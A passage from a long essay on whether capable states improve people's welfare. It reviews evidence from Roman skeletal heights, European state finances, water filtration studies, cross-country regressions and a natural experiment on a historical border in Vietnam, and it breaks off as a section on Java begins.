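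The Roman Empire built roads and aqueducts, shipped grain to its capital and for two centuries kept most of its wars at the frontiers, but its subjects were short. Judging from skeletons found in central Italy, men there averaged about 164 centimetres in the Roman period, roughly two centimetres less than in the Iron Age or the Middle Ages. In 2005 Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten compiled data from much of Europe and found that heights stagnated under the emperors and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries, as imperial rule in the west collapsed.

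This seems to support Scott's view of dark ages, but after Roman rule ended, people in much of the former western empire, above all in Britain, had fewer coins, fewer tiled roofs and worse pottery.

Disease probably explains part of the difference. The roads and ships that carried grain also carried infections, which kept circulating in Rome's large towns. A child who is often ill grows less on the same food. The peace and trade that the empire was good at providing may therefore have contributed to the Romans' shortness.

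Population density also affects living standards, because order allows a population to grow until each family has less land and eats less meat and milk. After the empire collapsed and plague arrived in 541, fewer people shared the same fields and herds. The survivors could grow taller because so many others had died, so their height is poor evidence that the collapse improved welfare.

Average adult height can also mislead because it leaves out people who died as children. Suppose 70 of every 100 children are healthy and will grow to 168 centimetres, while 30 are sickly and will reach only 160. If 20 of the sickly children die young, the surviving adults average 167 centimetres. If clean water saves those 20, the average falls to 165.6, although nobody is worse off. Height is also hard to study in the early Roman empire because many Romans cremated their dead and left no bones to measure.

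Roman heights are evidence against the simple view that good administration makes people healthy, but we cannot infer from them whether the same people would have lived better without the empire.

### What European states paid for

From about 1500 there are enough tax records to compare states by revenue, the usual proxy for state capacity. Ogilvie (2022), in *State Capacity and Economic Growth*, objects that a tax is a cost to those who pay it and that any benefit depends on how the state uses the money.

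State revenue also tracked prosperity poorly, except at the extremes. The Netherlands had the highest revenue per head and the highest income, while Poland, Russia, China and the Ottoman Empire had little of either. By 1750 Prussia had nearly the highest revenue in Europe outside the Netherlands, but it remained poor. England's economy grew quickly from 1650, but for 150 years its revenue per head resembled that of slow-growing France, Spain and Portugal. Ogilvie also doubts statistical estimates linking European revenues to later growth. Revenue figures omit forced labour, so they understate the resources some poor states could command. One Russian army of 35,000 soldiers had 13,000 serfs to dig its trenches and move its guns.

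Between about 1600 and 1820, European states spent perhaps 60% of their money on war and much of the rest on the debts of earlier wars. Civilian purposes received less than a fifth, and in Britain about 12%. Higher civilian spending did not bring Spain growth. In the late eighteenth century, Spain devoted about a third of its budget to civilian purposes, while Britain devoted less than a tenth. Spain also spent more on them in absolute terms, yet it stagnated while Britain industrialised.

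Ogilvie then examines five things that states did with their capacity.

The historian Patrick O'Brien argues that Britain's military spending helped its economy by securing overseas trade and building its financial institutions. Ogilvie answers that trade and finance were small parts of the economy, and that other countries fought the same wars without gaining from them. The Netherlands had Europe's best-funded state per head, but between 1795 and 1815 French annexation and British warfare destroyed its maritime trade and delayed its industrialization. Across Europe, the wars of 1793 to 1815 killed about five million people. Ogilvie compares military capacity to a protection racket because states mostly protected people from other states.

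This argument works well for Europe as a whole but less well for any single country. Poland's revenue was among the lowest in Europe, and between 1772 and 1795 its neighbours divided up its entire territory. A country's people could need a strong army even if everyone would have been better off if no state had one.

**Law and administration.** Courts help an economy when they protect everybody's property and contracts, but European courts also enforced the privileges of groups such as craft guilds. A guild could hold a legal monopoly in its town, exclude women and Jews from the trade and suppress new techniques. Europe's last guilds survived until 1883. Stronger states made such monopolies easier to enforce, so greater competence made harmful rules more effective, as the amplification hypothesis predicts.

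Ogilvie adds that professional officials were neither necessary nor sufficient for growth. England left local government to unpaid Justices of the Peace and grew rich, while China chose its officials by examination and became poorer between 1690 and 1840. China is the weaker example because, if Ma and Rubin are right, the Qing emperors could not see how much their officials were taking, so the state was less competent than its examinations suggest.

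**Infrastructure.** French governments built roads largely with forced labour. In Britain, local communities and turnpike trusts, which borrowed privately and charged tolls, did most of the road-building. In 1760 road travel in France was half as fast as in Britain, and by 1840 England and Wales had six times as much road per square kilometre as France. The trusts relied on Parliament for their legal powers, so the British state still mattered through its competence at writing rules that let others build.

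**Industrial policy.** The Calico Act of 1721 protected Britain's wool and silk industries, according to Ogilvie, though some economists credit it with protecting the young and much smaller cotton industry from Indian cloth. The Act banned pure cotton cloth, including cloth made in Britain, and may have delayed the mechanisation of textiles. Parliament constrained the king, but it did not stop established producers from using the law against newcomers, as Olson expected narrow lobbies to do.

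Ogilvie's clearest example on national culture comes from outside her period. Between 1970 and 1981, the Tanzanian government moved people into planned villages and gave their children a political education there. The study she cites found that the policy increased support for a strong central state, did not increase trust within or between ethnic groups, and weakened pressure for democratic accountability. This is one of the few cases in her review that fit the release hypothesis, since the government used its capacity to reduce a constraint on itself.

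Ogilvie concludes that states helped growth when they supplied basic public goods and constitutional scrutiny kept them from granting privileges. But she measures success by national income per head, which is only an average.

### Workers in the British war state

By 1800 the British state taxed heavily, borrowed cheaply and won most of its wars, while its economy industrialised faster than any other. Britain is therefore where a military state would be most likely to have enriched its people. London workers earned some of the highest wages in Europe in the eighteenth century, but their wages were already high before the state began to raise more revenue than its rivals.

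Workers also paid for much of the state's success. By Ogilvie's figures, indirect taxes made up about 70 to 80% of British revenue from 1755 to 1780. Many of these were duties on everyday goods such as beer, salt and soap. Well over a third of state spending in the second half of the eighteenth century went on servicing debt, so the tax system moved money from people who bought these goods to people who owned government bonds.

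The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the average British working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. That is very little for two generations in the world's leading industrial economy. The state was only one reason. Rapid population growth also held wages down, new machines destroyed some trades, and the long war with France made food more expensive.

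Heights are harder to interpret. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied military recruits and concluded that British men grew taller until the early nineteenth century and then shorter for several decades. John Komlos used similar records and dated the decline from the middle of the eighteenth century. Both findings depend on who enlisted. When civilian wages rise, tall, healthy men have better options than the army, and the average recruit becomes shorter even if the average man does not.

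Britain's growing towns were deadly. In the early 1840s William Farr, who compiled the national death statistics, put life expectancy at birth at 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. The British state had defeated Napoleon, but it did little about urban mortality for decades.

### Clean water

In the mid-nineteenth century, city governments in Europe and North America began building waterworks and sewers on a large scale. Death rates in cities then fell so far that by 1940 American cities were about as healthy as the countryside. If public works caused this decline, they are among the best examples of competent government improving welfare.

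David Cutler and Grant Miller made the strongest claim for public works in *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005). They studied 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936, relying on differences in when the cities began to filter or chlorinate their water. They estimated that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three quarters of the fall in infant mortality. They put the cost at about $500 per year of life saved, and the benefits at more than 23 times the cost.

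*Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019) extended the comparison to 25 cities and the years up to 1940. It also examined sewage treatment, reservoirs and aqueducts, bacterial limits for milk, and tuberculosis tests for cows. Water filtration reduced typhoid deaths by 36%, almost exactly what Cutler and Miller had found, but it reduced infant deaths by only 11 to 12%. The estimated reduction in total deaths, 1 to 2%, was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the other measures had a detectable benefit.

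Anderson and colleagues then obtained the original data and traced the disagreement step by step. For each change, the table gives the resulting estimate of how far filtration reduced deaths.

| Cumulative change to the 2005 analysis | All deaths | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15% | 35% |
| Remove years that relied on missing Memphis data entered as zero | 12% | 31% |
| Correct 79 of 410 infant death counts | – | 12% |
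| Use one method to estimate population throughout | 8% | – |
| Correct the dates when cities began treating water | 4% | 4% |
| Switch to the statistical model of Anderson and colleagues | 4% | 9% |

Cutler and Miller (2020) replied in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepting the data errors and agreeing that the effect on infants was much smaller than they had reported. They changed their estimate for deaths at all ages only slightly, from 43% of the decline attributed to clean water to 38% attributed to filtration.

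The remaining dispute is about seemingly minor judgements. Philadelphia opened its filters in stages between 1902 and 1909, and the two teams chose different years as the start. Anderson and colleagues sometimes count the year in which a filter opened as a fraction of a year, while Cutler and Miller count all of it. That choice alone moves the estimated effect on total deaths from 9% to 14%. The teams also estimate a city's population between censuses differently. Anderson and colleagues use one method throughout, but Cutler and Miller switch methods after 1917 to keep the death rates that the Census Bureau published at the time. A single method seems safer, because switching methods can create an apparent change in mortality.

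The recorded causes of death also support the smaller estimates. In 1900, typhoid killed 39 people per 100,000 in the 25 cities and diarrhoeal diseases killed 130, together about 9% of the 1,840 deaths per 100,000 from all causes. Filtration could therefore have cut total deaths by 12% or more only if it also prevented many deaths from other diseases. Joseph Ferrie and Werner Troesken argued that something like this happened in Chicago, where deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis fell after the city extended its water intake far out into Lake Michigan. The larger estimates therefore remain possible, but this evidence comes from one city that made several improvements close together.

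The published version, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), still reports that filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12%. This is a real benefit, but infant mortality in these cities fell by 79% between 1900 and 1940, and Anderson and colleagues calculate that it would still have fallen by about three quarters without any filtration plants.

These figures begin in 1900, when most large American cities already had sewers and death rates had been falling for decades. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary by the same researchers for the National Bureau of Economic Research, acknowledges that earlier public works might have mattered more. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin studied 60 Massachusetts municipalities between 1880 and 1920 and found that clean water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in deaths among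 children under five and nearly half of the fall among infants. In Paris, Lionel Kesztenbaum and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal found that connecting a neighbourhood to the sewers added several years to its residents' lives.

In *Sanitary infrastructures and the decline of mortality in Germany, 1877–1913*, Gallardo-Albarrán (2020) found that clean water saved lives in German cities, though fewer than earlier research had suggested, and that poor waste disposal could limit the benefit. *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective*, a later survey of research from many countries, attributes roughly 10 to 30% of the fall in infant mortality to water and sanitation. That is well below the claims made in 2005, but few other actions by nineteenth-century governments had as large an effect.

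### Competence, medical knowledge and the vote

Nobody can divide the improvement neatly between better administration, better medicine and wider voting rights, because each was of limited use without the others. In the late 1840s, London's energetic sanitary officials believed that foul air caused disease, so they flushed the city's cesspools into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. Greater efficiency would have put more sewage in the river. Cholera killed about 14,000 people in London in 1848–49.

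Medical knowledge changed what competent officials tried to do. Engineers first developed water filters to remove colour and cloudiness. Once bacteriologists identified the germs that cause typhoid and cholera, cities had a reason to pay for filters even when the water looked clean. Chlorination, which began in Jersey City in 1908, needed only cheap bleaching powder and somebody to add it reliably.

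Policies that depended on constant enforcement required more than knowledge. A filtration plant serves every household connected to it, whereas a milk law requires inspectors to check many farmers and dealers who would rather not be inspected. Cleveland passed a law on testing cows in 1906 but did not enforce it at first. Illinois dairy farmers persuaded their legislature to forbid cities from requiring the test. Weak enforcement may be why Anderson and colleagues found no benefit from the milk laws. However, they also found no benefit for tuberculosis in the largest cities, which employed the most inspectors.

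The effect of voting rights depended on who received them. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta studied English and Welsh towns between 1868 and 1886 and found that extending the local vote at first reduced spending on sanitation and similar amenities, probably because the new middle-class voters paid the local taxes. Spending rose only as the vote spread further. In the United States, Grant Miller found in 2008 that when states gave women the vote, local spending on public health rose quickly and child mortality fell by 8 to 15%, because fewer children died of infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent. That fall is about as large as the estimated effect of water filtration on infant mortality. The hygiene campaigns that women's votes brought about still needed capable health departments and the new science of germs.

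Some people benefited despite having hardly any political power. Most Black residents of Southern cities could not vote, yet many received the same piped water as their white neighbours. Troesken argues that Black and white families lived so close together that a city could not protect one group from typhoid while neglecting the other. According to NBER, chlorination reduced Black infant mortality by 9% but had no observable effect on white infants, perhaps because white families were better able to boil their water or their children were better fed. If Troesken is right, a city with strictly separate neighbourhoods would have had less reason to protect its Black residents.

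## Comparisons across countries

Researchers compare many countries to test whether people generally live better under capable states, which evidence from Britain and a few dozen American cities cannot show. They score each state on a feature, such as hiring by merit, and record an outcome, such as income or infant mortality. They then estimate how closely the two move together, holding constant other things that might affect both, such as schooling.

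### Income

Early studies relied on ratings that consultancies sold to foreign investors. The raters knew which economies were booming and may have given those governments better marks for that reason. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, instead asked 126 experts how governments in 35 developing countries hired and rewarded their officials. The questions covered matters such as entrance examinations, length of service and pay in the main economic agencies. Evans and Rauch used the answers to score how Weberian each bureaucracy had been between 1970 and 1990.

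Countries with higher scores grew much faster. With income and schooling in 1965 held constant, each extra point on a scale of about 14 points was associated with 16 percentage points more growth over the twenty years. For a country that would otherwise have grown by 40% in total, that is about half a percentage point more growth a year.

Much of this result comes from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had very high scores and exceptional growth. When Evans and Rauch allowed for the possibility that something else set these four apart, the estimated effect of bureaucracy fell by 60%, though it remained statistically significant. That adjustment is right if the four grew fast because of something else they shared, such as access to American markets, but it removes part of a real effect if they grew fast because of their bureaucracies. Four countries are too few to tell which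 explanation is correct.

Countries also differ in ways that nobody has measured. Researchers with data over a long period can get around this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Suppose one country always scores 3 for merit and grows by 3% a year, while another scores 1 and grows by 1%. Each point of merit seems to add a percentage point of growth. But if the second country raises its score to 2 and still grows by 1%, something other than merit probably made the first one grow faster.

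*Bureaucracy and Growth* (Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell, 2020) compares bureaucracy and economic growth in countries across the world, with some records going back to 1789. It uses data from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks experts to rate political institutions year by year. The paper concludes that earlier comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship. Its own estimates are mostly positive but modest, and usually too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This held across different measures of bureaucracy, statistical methods and period lengths.

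This doesn't prove that bureaucracy has no effect on growth. Ratings of a nineteenth-century civil service are bound to be rough, and rough measurement tends to hide a real effect. Cornell and colleagues found signs of a stronger relationship in recent decades, perhaps because modern production is more complex and depends more on officials. VoxEU's *Bureaucracy and development* reports that, after the Second World War, countries grew faster in periods when they hired more on merit.

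Newer studies of overall state capacity find a positive effect on income or growth, though not always a large one. Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and economic development* (2024) quotes a paper by Trung Vu that lets the effect differ between countries and allows for unobserved influences that many countries share. In that paper, a rise of one standard deviation in capacity, a typical difference between countries, predicts 6 to 7% higher income per person. This equals about three years of ordinary growth and is less than half of what conventional methods imply. *Forging Strength* (Imam and Jalles, 2025) covers up to 130 countries from 1970 to 2022 and finds that improvements in capacity led to lasting gains in growth, mainly in emerging and developing economies.

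### Taxes and parliaments in Europe

Dincecco and Katz, in *State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance*, looked further back, at 11 European countries between 1650 and 1913. In each, they dated fiscal centralisation to when the national government first taxed the whole country at uniform rates, which ended separate bargains with each province. They dated limited government to when parliament gained stable control of the annual budget.

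Income per head grew 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points a year faster after centralisation, a large increase given average growth of 0.62%. Limited government had no significant independent link with growth once Dincecco and Katz allowed for events that affected all of Europe in the same year. In one version of their analysis, growth was highest in countries with both reforms, but in another this combined effect was not significant.

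The income data before 1820 are poor. Dincecco and Katz had estimates for 1600, 1700 and 1820, and drew straight lines between them. France, Prussia, Piedmont and the Low Countries all centralised between 1789 and 1806, which falls between the 1700 and 1820 estimates, so the data can show a change in their growth only after 1820. French armies also imposed or provoked most of these reforms, and often abolished guilds and rewrote the law at about the same time. The estimated effect of uniform taxation may include the effects of those changes. Dincecco and Katz say that their estimates are "not causal in nature".

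The order of the reforms matters for the release hypothesis, in which capable rulers stop needing anyone's consent. In most of these countries parliament won control of the budget decades after centralisation, for example in 1848 in Prussia and after 1870 in France. Rulers who could tax the whole country therefore did not escape parliament for good. Constraints also did not have to come before capacity, although Ma and Rubin's model of China implies that they must. But rulers often gave way only after a revolution or a military defeat, and the data stop in 1913. Extending the data to 1940 would make the evidence much less reassuring, because Austria, Spain and Portugal became dictatorships between the world wars, as did Germany and Italy, the states that Prussia and Piedmont had formed.

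### When constraints help growth

The economic value of constraints on rulers may depend on how rich a country already is. Hanson (2014), in *Forging then Taming Leviathan*, distinguishes two ways to grow. A poor country can copy technology that exists elsewhere, which mainly takes investment, order and public works. A rich country has little left to copy and has to invent. Officials are bad at picking which inventions will succeed, and constraints help stop rulers from interfering or protecting favoured firms.

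Hanson tested how constraints on rulers and the state's basic authority affected investment and productivity in up to 84 countries between 1960 and 2005. He measured constraints by the number of separate actors who had to agree before policy could change. In poor countries, constraints had no effect on investment or productivity, while the state's basic authority had a strong positive effect on both. In rich countries, constraints helped, especially with productivity. Constraints may not help poor countries partly because people who can block a ruler's theft can also block land reform.

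However, *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth* (Knutsen 2013) found that democracy raised growth in Sub-Saharan Africa, where states have historically been weak. This result and Hanson's can both be right, because elections can remove a bad ruler even where few others can veto his policies. *State Capacity and Growth Regimes* (Imam and Temple 2024) studied 108 developing countries and found that high capacity helped to sustain growth and limit economic collapses, but that the benefits of democracy were sometimes more striking. Hanson's result doesn't justify unconstrained rule in poor countries, particularly since constraints also protect people from violence, which growth figures leave out.

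### Infant mortality, food and schooling

Democracies tend to have lower infant mortality than dictatorships, but they also tend to have more capable states. In *State or Regime?*, Dietrich and Bernhard tried to separate the effects of democracy and state capacity, using infant mortality data from up to 88 developing countries between 1984 and 2012. They measured state capacity with ratings from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service for investors, which scores law and order from 0 to 6 and bureaucratic quality from 0 to 4. The table gives their estimates with both scores and the level of democracy in the same analysis.

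| Outcome | One more point of law and order | One more point of bureaucratic quality | More democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | 0.4% lower | 2% lower | No clear link |
| Food supply per person | 0.7% higher | No clear link | Lower |
| Years of primary schooling | Just under 1% higher | No clear link | Higher |

Democracy's apparent effect in reducing infant mortality was no longer significant when the analysis included the two capacity scores. Bureaucratic quality had a similar effect under democratic and authoritarian governments, which suggests that dictators with good health departments use them to reduce infant deaths. That fits Fukuyama's view that almost all governments want public health.

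Schooling was different, because under authoritarian governments each extra point of bureaucratic quality went with 3.2% fewer years of primary school. Dietrich and Bernhard suggest that such governments often build their economies on low-wage labour and invest little in people. The amplification hypothesis would predict this, because a better bureaucracy helps rulers do whatever they already want. But the effect of law and order on schooling disappeared when Dietrich and Bernhard added other controls, so the schooling results are their weakest.

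The effects on health are also small. By these estimates, moving from the worst possible bureaucracy to the best would lower infant mortality by about 8%, while the average fall over the period was more than 30%. The estimates hold income constant, so they exclude any lives that a capable state saves by making its people richer. On the other hand, the analysis compares countries with each other as well as with their own past, a kind of comparison that Cornell and colleagues found misleading for growth.

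It also measures democracy only in the previous year. In *Democracy and Human Development* (2012), John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Rodrigo Alfaro found that infant mortality had little connection with a country's current level of democracy but was linked to its accumulated experience of democracy over the past century. Clinics and trained nurses take decades to build up, so a year may be too short for voters to have much effect.

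### Life satisfaction

Besley and colleagues compared average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, across the three types of state in their theory. People in special-interest states, whose rulers favour their own group, scored almost a point higher than those in weak states. People in common-interest states, which spend mainly on public goods, scored more than two points higher than those in weak states, and their satisfaction was more equal.

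Part of this pattern comes from how the variables were measured. One of the three kinds of state capacity, the ability to deliver public services, is an average of educational attainment and life expectancy. Both are aspects of welfare, so the correlation partly shows that people who live long and go to school are more satisfied with their lives. Countries were also classified into types partly by income, although leaving income out made little difference to the result for common-interest states.

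The comparison also covers only 61 countries. All 21 of the common-interest states are rich. South Korea, Uruguay and Costa Rica are in the same group as China and Iran, and Afghanistan and Somalia are missing. A gap of two points on a scale of ten is very large, but it is between rich democracies and much poorer countries, which differ in more than state capacity.

### COVID-19

In the COVID-19 pandemic, every government faced the same disease within a few months. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between infections and indices of pandemic preparedness, which score features such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The United States had ranked first on one of these indices in 2019.

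Infection rates were lower in countries where more people trusted their government, and lower still where more people trusted each other. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%.

Limiting infections depended on people's cooperation, because a government that can close restaurants still can't watch every family dinner. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* argues more generally that compliance with laws and taxes depends on whether people believe the government is acting in the public interest. Competence may still matter indirectly, because a government that has served people well for years may earn their trust. Infections were also lower in less corrupt countries,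 and many measures of state capacity include low corruption. The result counts against preparedness on paper more than against competence in general.

### Repression

States can harm their people by using violence or by failing to stop it. In *State Capacity, State Failure, and Human Rights*, Neil Englehart (2009) compared countries over time and found that more capable states generally had better records on killing, torture and other physical abuse. He argued that a weak government often cannot control its own police and soldiers. Where such a government collapses, as Somalia's did in 1991, militias and clans do much of the killing, and a working police force would probably save many lives.

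A strong state can repress people with less bloodshed than a weak one. If it knows who its opponents are, it can arrest the organisers before a protest begins, and the prospect of arrest will keep others at home. Records of physical abuse include at most the arrests, and omit everyone who was too frightened to protest. If recorded abuse falls as state capacity grows, the state may be treating people better, or its threats may have become more effective.

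Besley and colleagues measure civil war and state repression separately. Between 2006 and 2016, 22 of 170 countries had at least one year of civil war, while 76 had at least one year of repression, measured by political purges. Civil war was most common among weak states, and repression was most common among special-interest states, which have intermediate capacity. China had exceptionally high repression. A weak state that becomes more capable may thus have less civil war but more repression. Most people would prefer that if they had to choose, but it is a worse outcome for dissidents and persecuted minorities. Besley and colleagues' index of peacefulness counts a year of repression as half as bad as a year of civil war, though another researcher could reasonably choose a different weight.

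Common-interest states have the highest capacity and few civil wars or purges, but they also tend to have strong constraints on their rulers, so this comparison cannot show whether capacity or constraints keep people safe. The raw counts do not settle it either. Of the 22 countries with civil wars, 20 never had strong constraints in those years. Of the 76 with purges, 53 (70%) lacked them, but so did about two thirds of all countries.

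More sensitive measures of repression can overlap with the definition of democracy. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones showed in 2014 that democracy predicts some kinds of repression much better than others, partly because of this overlap. If an index counts free speech as part of democracy, countries that score as democratic will naturally have less censorship.

### What "state capacity" measures

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the whole field of state capacity research relies on circular reasoning. On Econlib, he illustrates the problem with an invented theory that countries develop because they have "social capacity", which we can recognise by how developed they are. He considers "state capacity" scarcely better. In his view, researchers who use the term exclude governments that are bloated, inefficient or overcentralised, so they end up saying that good government is good. They can attribute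 a government's successes to its capacity and any disasters it causes to a lack of capacity.

The objection is right about measures that contain the outcome, such as the one Besley and colleagues built from life expectancy and schooling. It is much weaker against Evans and Rauch's measure, because whether a ministry holds entrance examinations doesn't depend on how fast the economy is growing. Expert ratings fall in between. In *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, Savoia and Sen report that the International Country Risk Guide's scores for bureaucratic quality and the rule of law have a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they always move together). Its scores for the risk of expropriation and of broken government contracts have a correlation of 0.90. These qualities may really occur together, or experts may form one overall impression of a country and apply it to every question.

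Tax revenue per head has the advantage of not depending on anyone's impression. But Caplan argues in *The Underbelly of State Capacity*, on Bet On It, that it measures how much a state extracts, though a state that taxes lightly might be capable of much more. He adds that anyone who believes higher taxes per head cause growth has adopted the simpler theory that big government is good for growth. Savoia and Sen also regard revenue as a result of capacity rather than a measure of its quality. It rises and falls with the business cycle and depends on how willing citizens are to pay.

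Rogers and Weller prefer the share of revenue that comes from income tax as a measure. It reflects how demanding a tax the state can administer, because income tax officials have to know what people earn, whereas customs officials only have to watch a port. The share still depends partly on policy, since a capable government may choose to tax sales instead.

The economic historians Mark Koyama and Noel Johnson use tax per head but call it imperfect. In *Competition Among States Wasn't Sufficient for Religious Liberty* (Cato Unbound, 2019), they point out that the Ottoman sultan could seize any subject's property, yet by the late seventeenth century collected far less per person than the king of France. In Mann's terms, revenue per head reflects a state's infrastructural power, and a despot may have little of it. This answers the charge that the measure is meaningless, but Ogilvie's objection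 remains because revenue doesn't show what the money paid for.

In his reply to Caplan, Bet On It's *Koyama Responds on State Capacity*, Koyama accepts that state capacity is correlated with many other possible causes of growth, but says the same is true of every cause economists study. A sceptic can always propose another explanation for one result, but that becomes harder when many papers point the same way, and some recent ones trace specific causes. Koyama also claims less for capacity than Caplan says the field does. He thinks markets and invention produced modern growth, while capacity helps to explain why war did not destroy Britain's prosperity as it had Renaissance Italy's.

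The number of papers is weak evidence if they share a flaw. If wealth builds capable states, a hundred studies that don't account for this will all show a correlation between capacity and wealth. Koyama's better argument rests on studies that trace specific causes.

### Whether prosperity comes first

The economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter, writing for the American Institute for Economic Research, argue that wealth mainly leads to state capacity, rather than the reverse. A rich country with a weak state is a target for attack, so either a stronger neighbour conquers it or it builds a strong state to defend itself. Researchers who study the surviving countries therefore never see the combination of wealth and a weak state.

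Conquest could make state capacity look like a cause of wealth even if it isn't. Suppose there are ten rich countries and ten poor ones, and half of each group have capable states, so capacity is unrelated to wealth. Neighbours then conquer the five rich countries with weak states. Every remaining rich country is now capable, compared with half of the poor ones. VoxEU reports a similar pattern in real data from 2016, when no high-income country except oil exporters had a bureaucracy that scored below the world average.

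Conquest has been rare since 1945, so in recent data Geloso and Salter's argument depends mostly on rich countries building up their states. But among the developing countries that Evans and Rauch studied, the richer ones did not have more Weberian bureaucracies at the start. In Europe, Dincecco and Katz found no unusual growth in the ten years before a country centralised its taxes, though for the early cases the data for those years are straight-line estimates. The argument also weakens Koyama's claim less than it weakens stronger ones, because if rich countries need capable states to avoid conquest, capacity protects prosperity even if it did not create it.

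Researchers often hold a country's income constant to keep the effect of wealth on the state out of their estimates. *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, did this and also compared each country with its own past. It tested the economist Tyler Cowen's idea that a strong state and free markets support each other, and found that capacity and economic freedom are substitutes, so each adds less to growth where the other is already high. Cowen replied in a 2020 Marginal Revolution post of the same title that his claim concerned living standards, not the growth rate at a given income. If a capable state made a country rich fifty years ago, holding income constant removes that benefit from the estimate, but leaving income out lets the effect of wealth on the state back in. Either choice can bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not correct this.

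Comparisons across countries can still count against some claims, such as the claim that capable states generally use their strength to impoverish their subjects, since the most capable states have the richest and most satisfied people. But most of those states are democracies with strong courts and legislatures, so they provide little evidence of what competence does without such constraints. Capable states whose rulers answer to nobody would provide better evidence, but there are few of them. Geloso and Salter name the Soviet Union and Cuba as strong states with low development, yet Cuba for decades reported infant mortality close to that of rich countries.

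Geloso and Salter suggest a better test, which is to find a prosperous society with a weak state that a stronger state absorbed, and estimate how its people would have fared if it had stayed independent.

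## Natural experiments in Vietnam, Java, Rwanda and Germany

Economists can come close to Geloso and Salter's test by comparing villages that a state absorbed with neighbouring villages that it left alone for another century. They have studied old borders between such areas in Vietnam, Rwanda and Germany, and the land around colonial sugar factories in Java. In each place, later governments inherited what an earlier state had built and used it for their own aims. If the amplification hypothesis is right, that inheritance should have helped people when those governments wanted to help them and harmed people when they did not.

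### Vietnam

The kingdom of Dai Viet, in what is now northern Vietnam, governed through its villages. The court set how much tax and how many conscripts each village owed, and the village decided who paid and who served. Villagers also kept the registers of people and land and looked after public works. After a reform in 1461, they elected their councils by male suffrage. Peasants in the Khmer empire, which ruled the far south, instead paid tribute to a landowner in return for protection, and the landowner passed a share up to a more powerful patron.

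Dai Viet expanded southwards, and in 1698 it organised the easternmost Khmer province into Vietnamese-style villages. Its administration advanced no further for more than a century. *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) argues that the border's position was an accident of court politics. In 1622 a Khmer king leased the right to tax the area to a Vietnamese ruler for five years in return for naval help against Siam, and the Khmer never recovered the area. Civil wars in both countries then delayed any further advance until the 1820s and 1830s. The French arrived a few decades later, so villages west of the line had little time under Dai Viet's institutions before colonial rule.

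Dell and colleagues compared villages within 25 kilometres of the line. In surveys from 2002 to 2012, households on the side that Dai Viet organised first consumed about a third more. The gap hardly changed when they excluded Ho Chi Minh City, or when they analysed river and non-river stretches of the border separately. Adults on the Dai Viet side had almost a year more schooling, enough to account for about a third of the difference in living standards. French maps already show more telegraph lines on that side in 1878 and more paved roads in 1926, and household incomes there were about 24% higher in the early 1970s.

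As a check, Dell and colleagues compared villages on either side of Dai Viet's earlier southern borders. Both sides had lived under village government for hundreds of years, so a few extra decades on one side should have made little difference. The gap was small and could easily be due to chance.

Dai Viet's officials cannot have caused the modern gap directly, because the same French colonial, South Vietnamese and communist governments have since ruled both sides of the border. Dell and colleagues think that villagers who once had to organise themselves to meet the court's quotas passed on the habit of working together. Their evidence comes from the Vietnam War, when the American and South Vietnamese governments collected regular reports on nearly all of the South's 18,000 hamlets. A 1967 reform had just given villages elected councils and control of their budgets. The table gives the 1969–1973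 average for places near the border and the estimated advantage of the Dai Viet side.

| | Average | Dai Viet side |
|---|---|---|
| Households take part in civic organisations | 37% | +26 points |
| Households attend village government meetings | 37% | +10 points |
| Village government collects taxes systematically | 84% | +6 points |
| Government medical services available | 39% | +20 points |
| Pupils complete primary school | 61% | +9 points |
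| Village government helps needy households | 30% | +14 points |

Local officials helped to compile these reports, and well-organised villages may have been better at reporting good news. However, a separate opinion survey found that people on the Dai Viet side were about 10 points more likely to call their local government responsive. They were also 11 points more likely to say that the national government performed poorly, so they did not favour government in general. Services run by the province did not differ between the two sides, which suggests that the advantage came from the villages.

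People who can organise a clinic can also organise an armed group. Villages on the Dai Viet side were more likely to have a squad of locally recruited, part-time Viet Cong guerrillas. These villages could also be hard on outsiders. Dell and colleagues quote the political scientist Samuel Popkin, who wrote that someone from another village who tried to farm there was likely to find his crops destroyed, even well into the French period.

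Vietnam is good evidence that a demanding state can leave people better off. But Dai Viet's demands came with elected councils that constrained local rulers, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the councils from those of the demands. The combination fits Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor, in which state and society strengthen each other. There is no comparable evidence on whether the peasants who paid Dai Viet's taxes and fought in its wars lived better than their Khmer neighbours, because the Khmer state kept no local records.

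### Java

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch colonial government in Java ran the Cultivation System, which made peasants work on export crops such as sugar and coffee for low wages. The profits went to the Netherlands.

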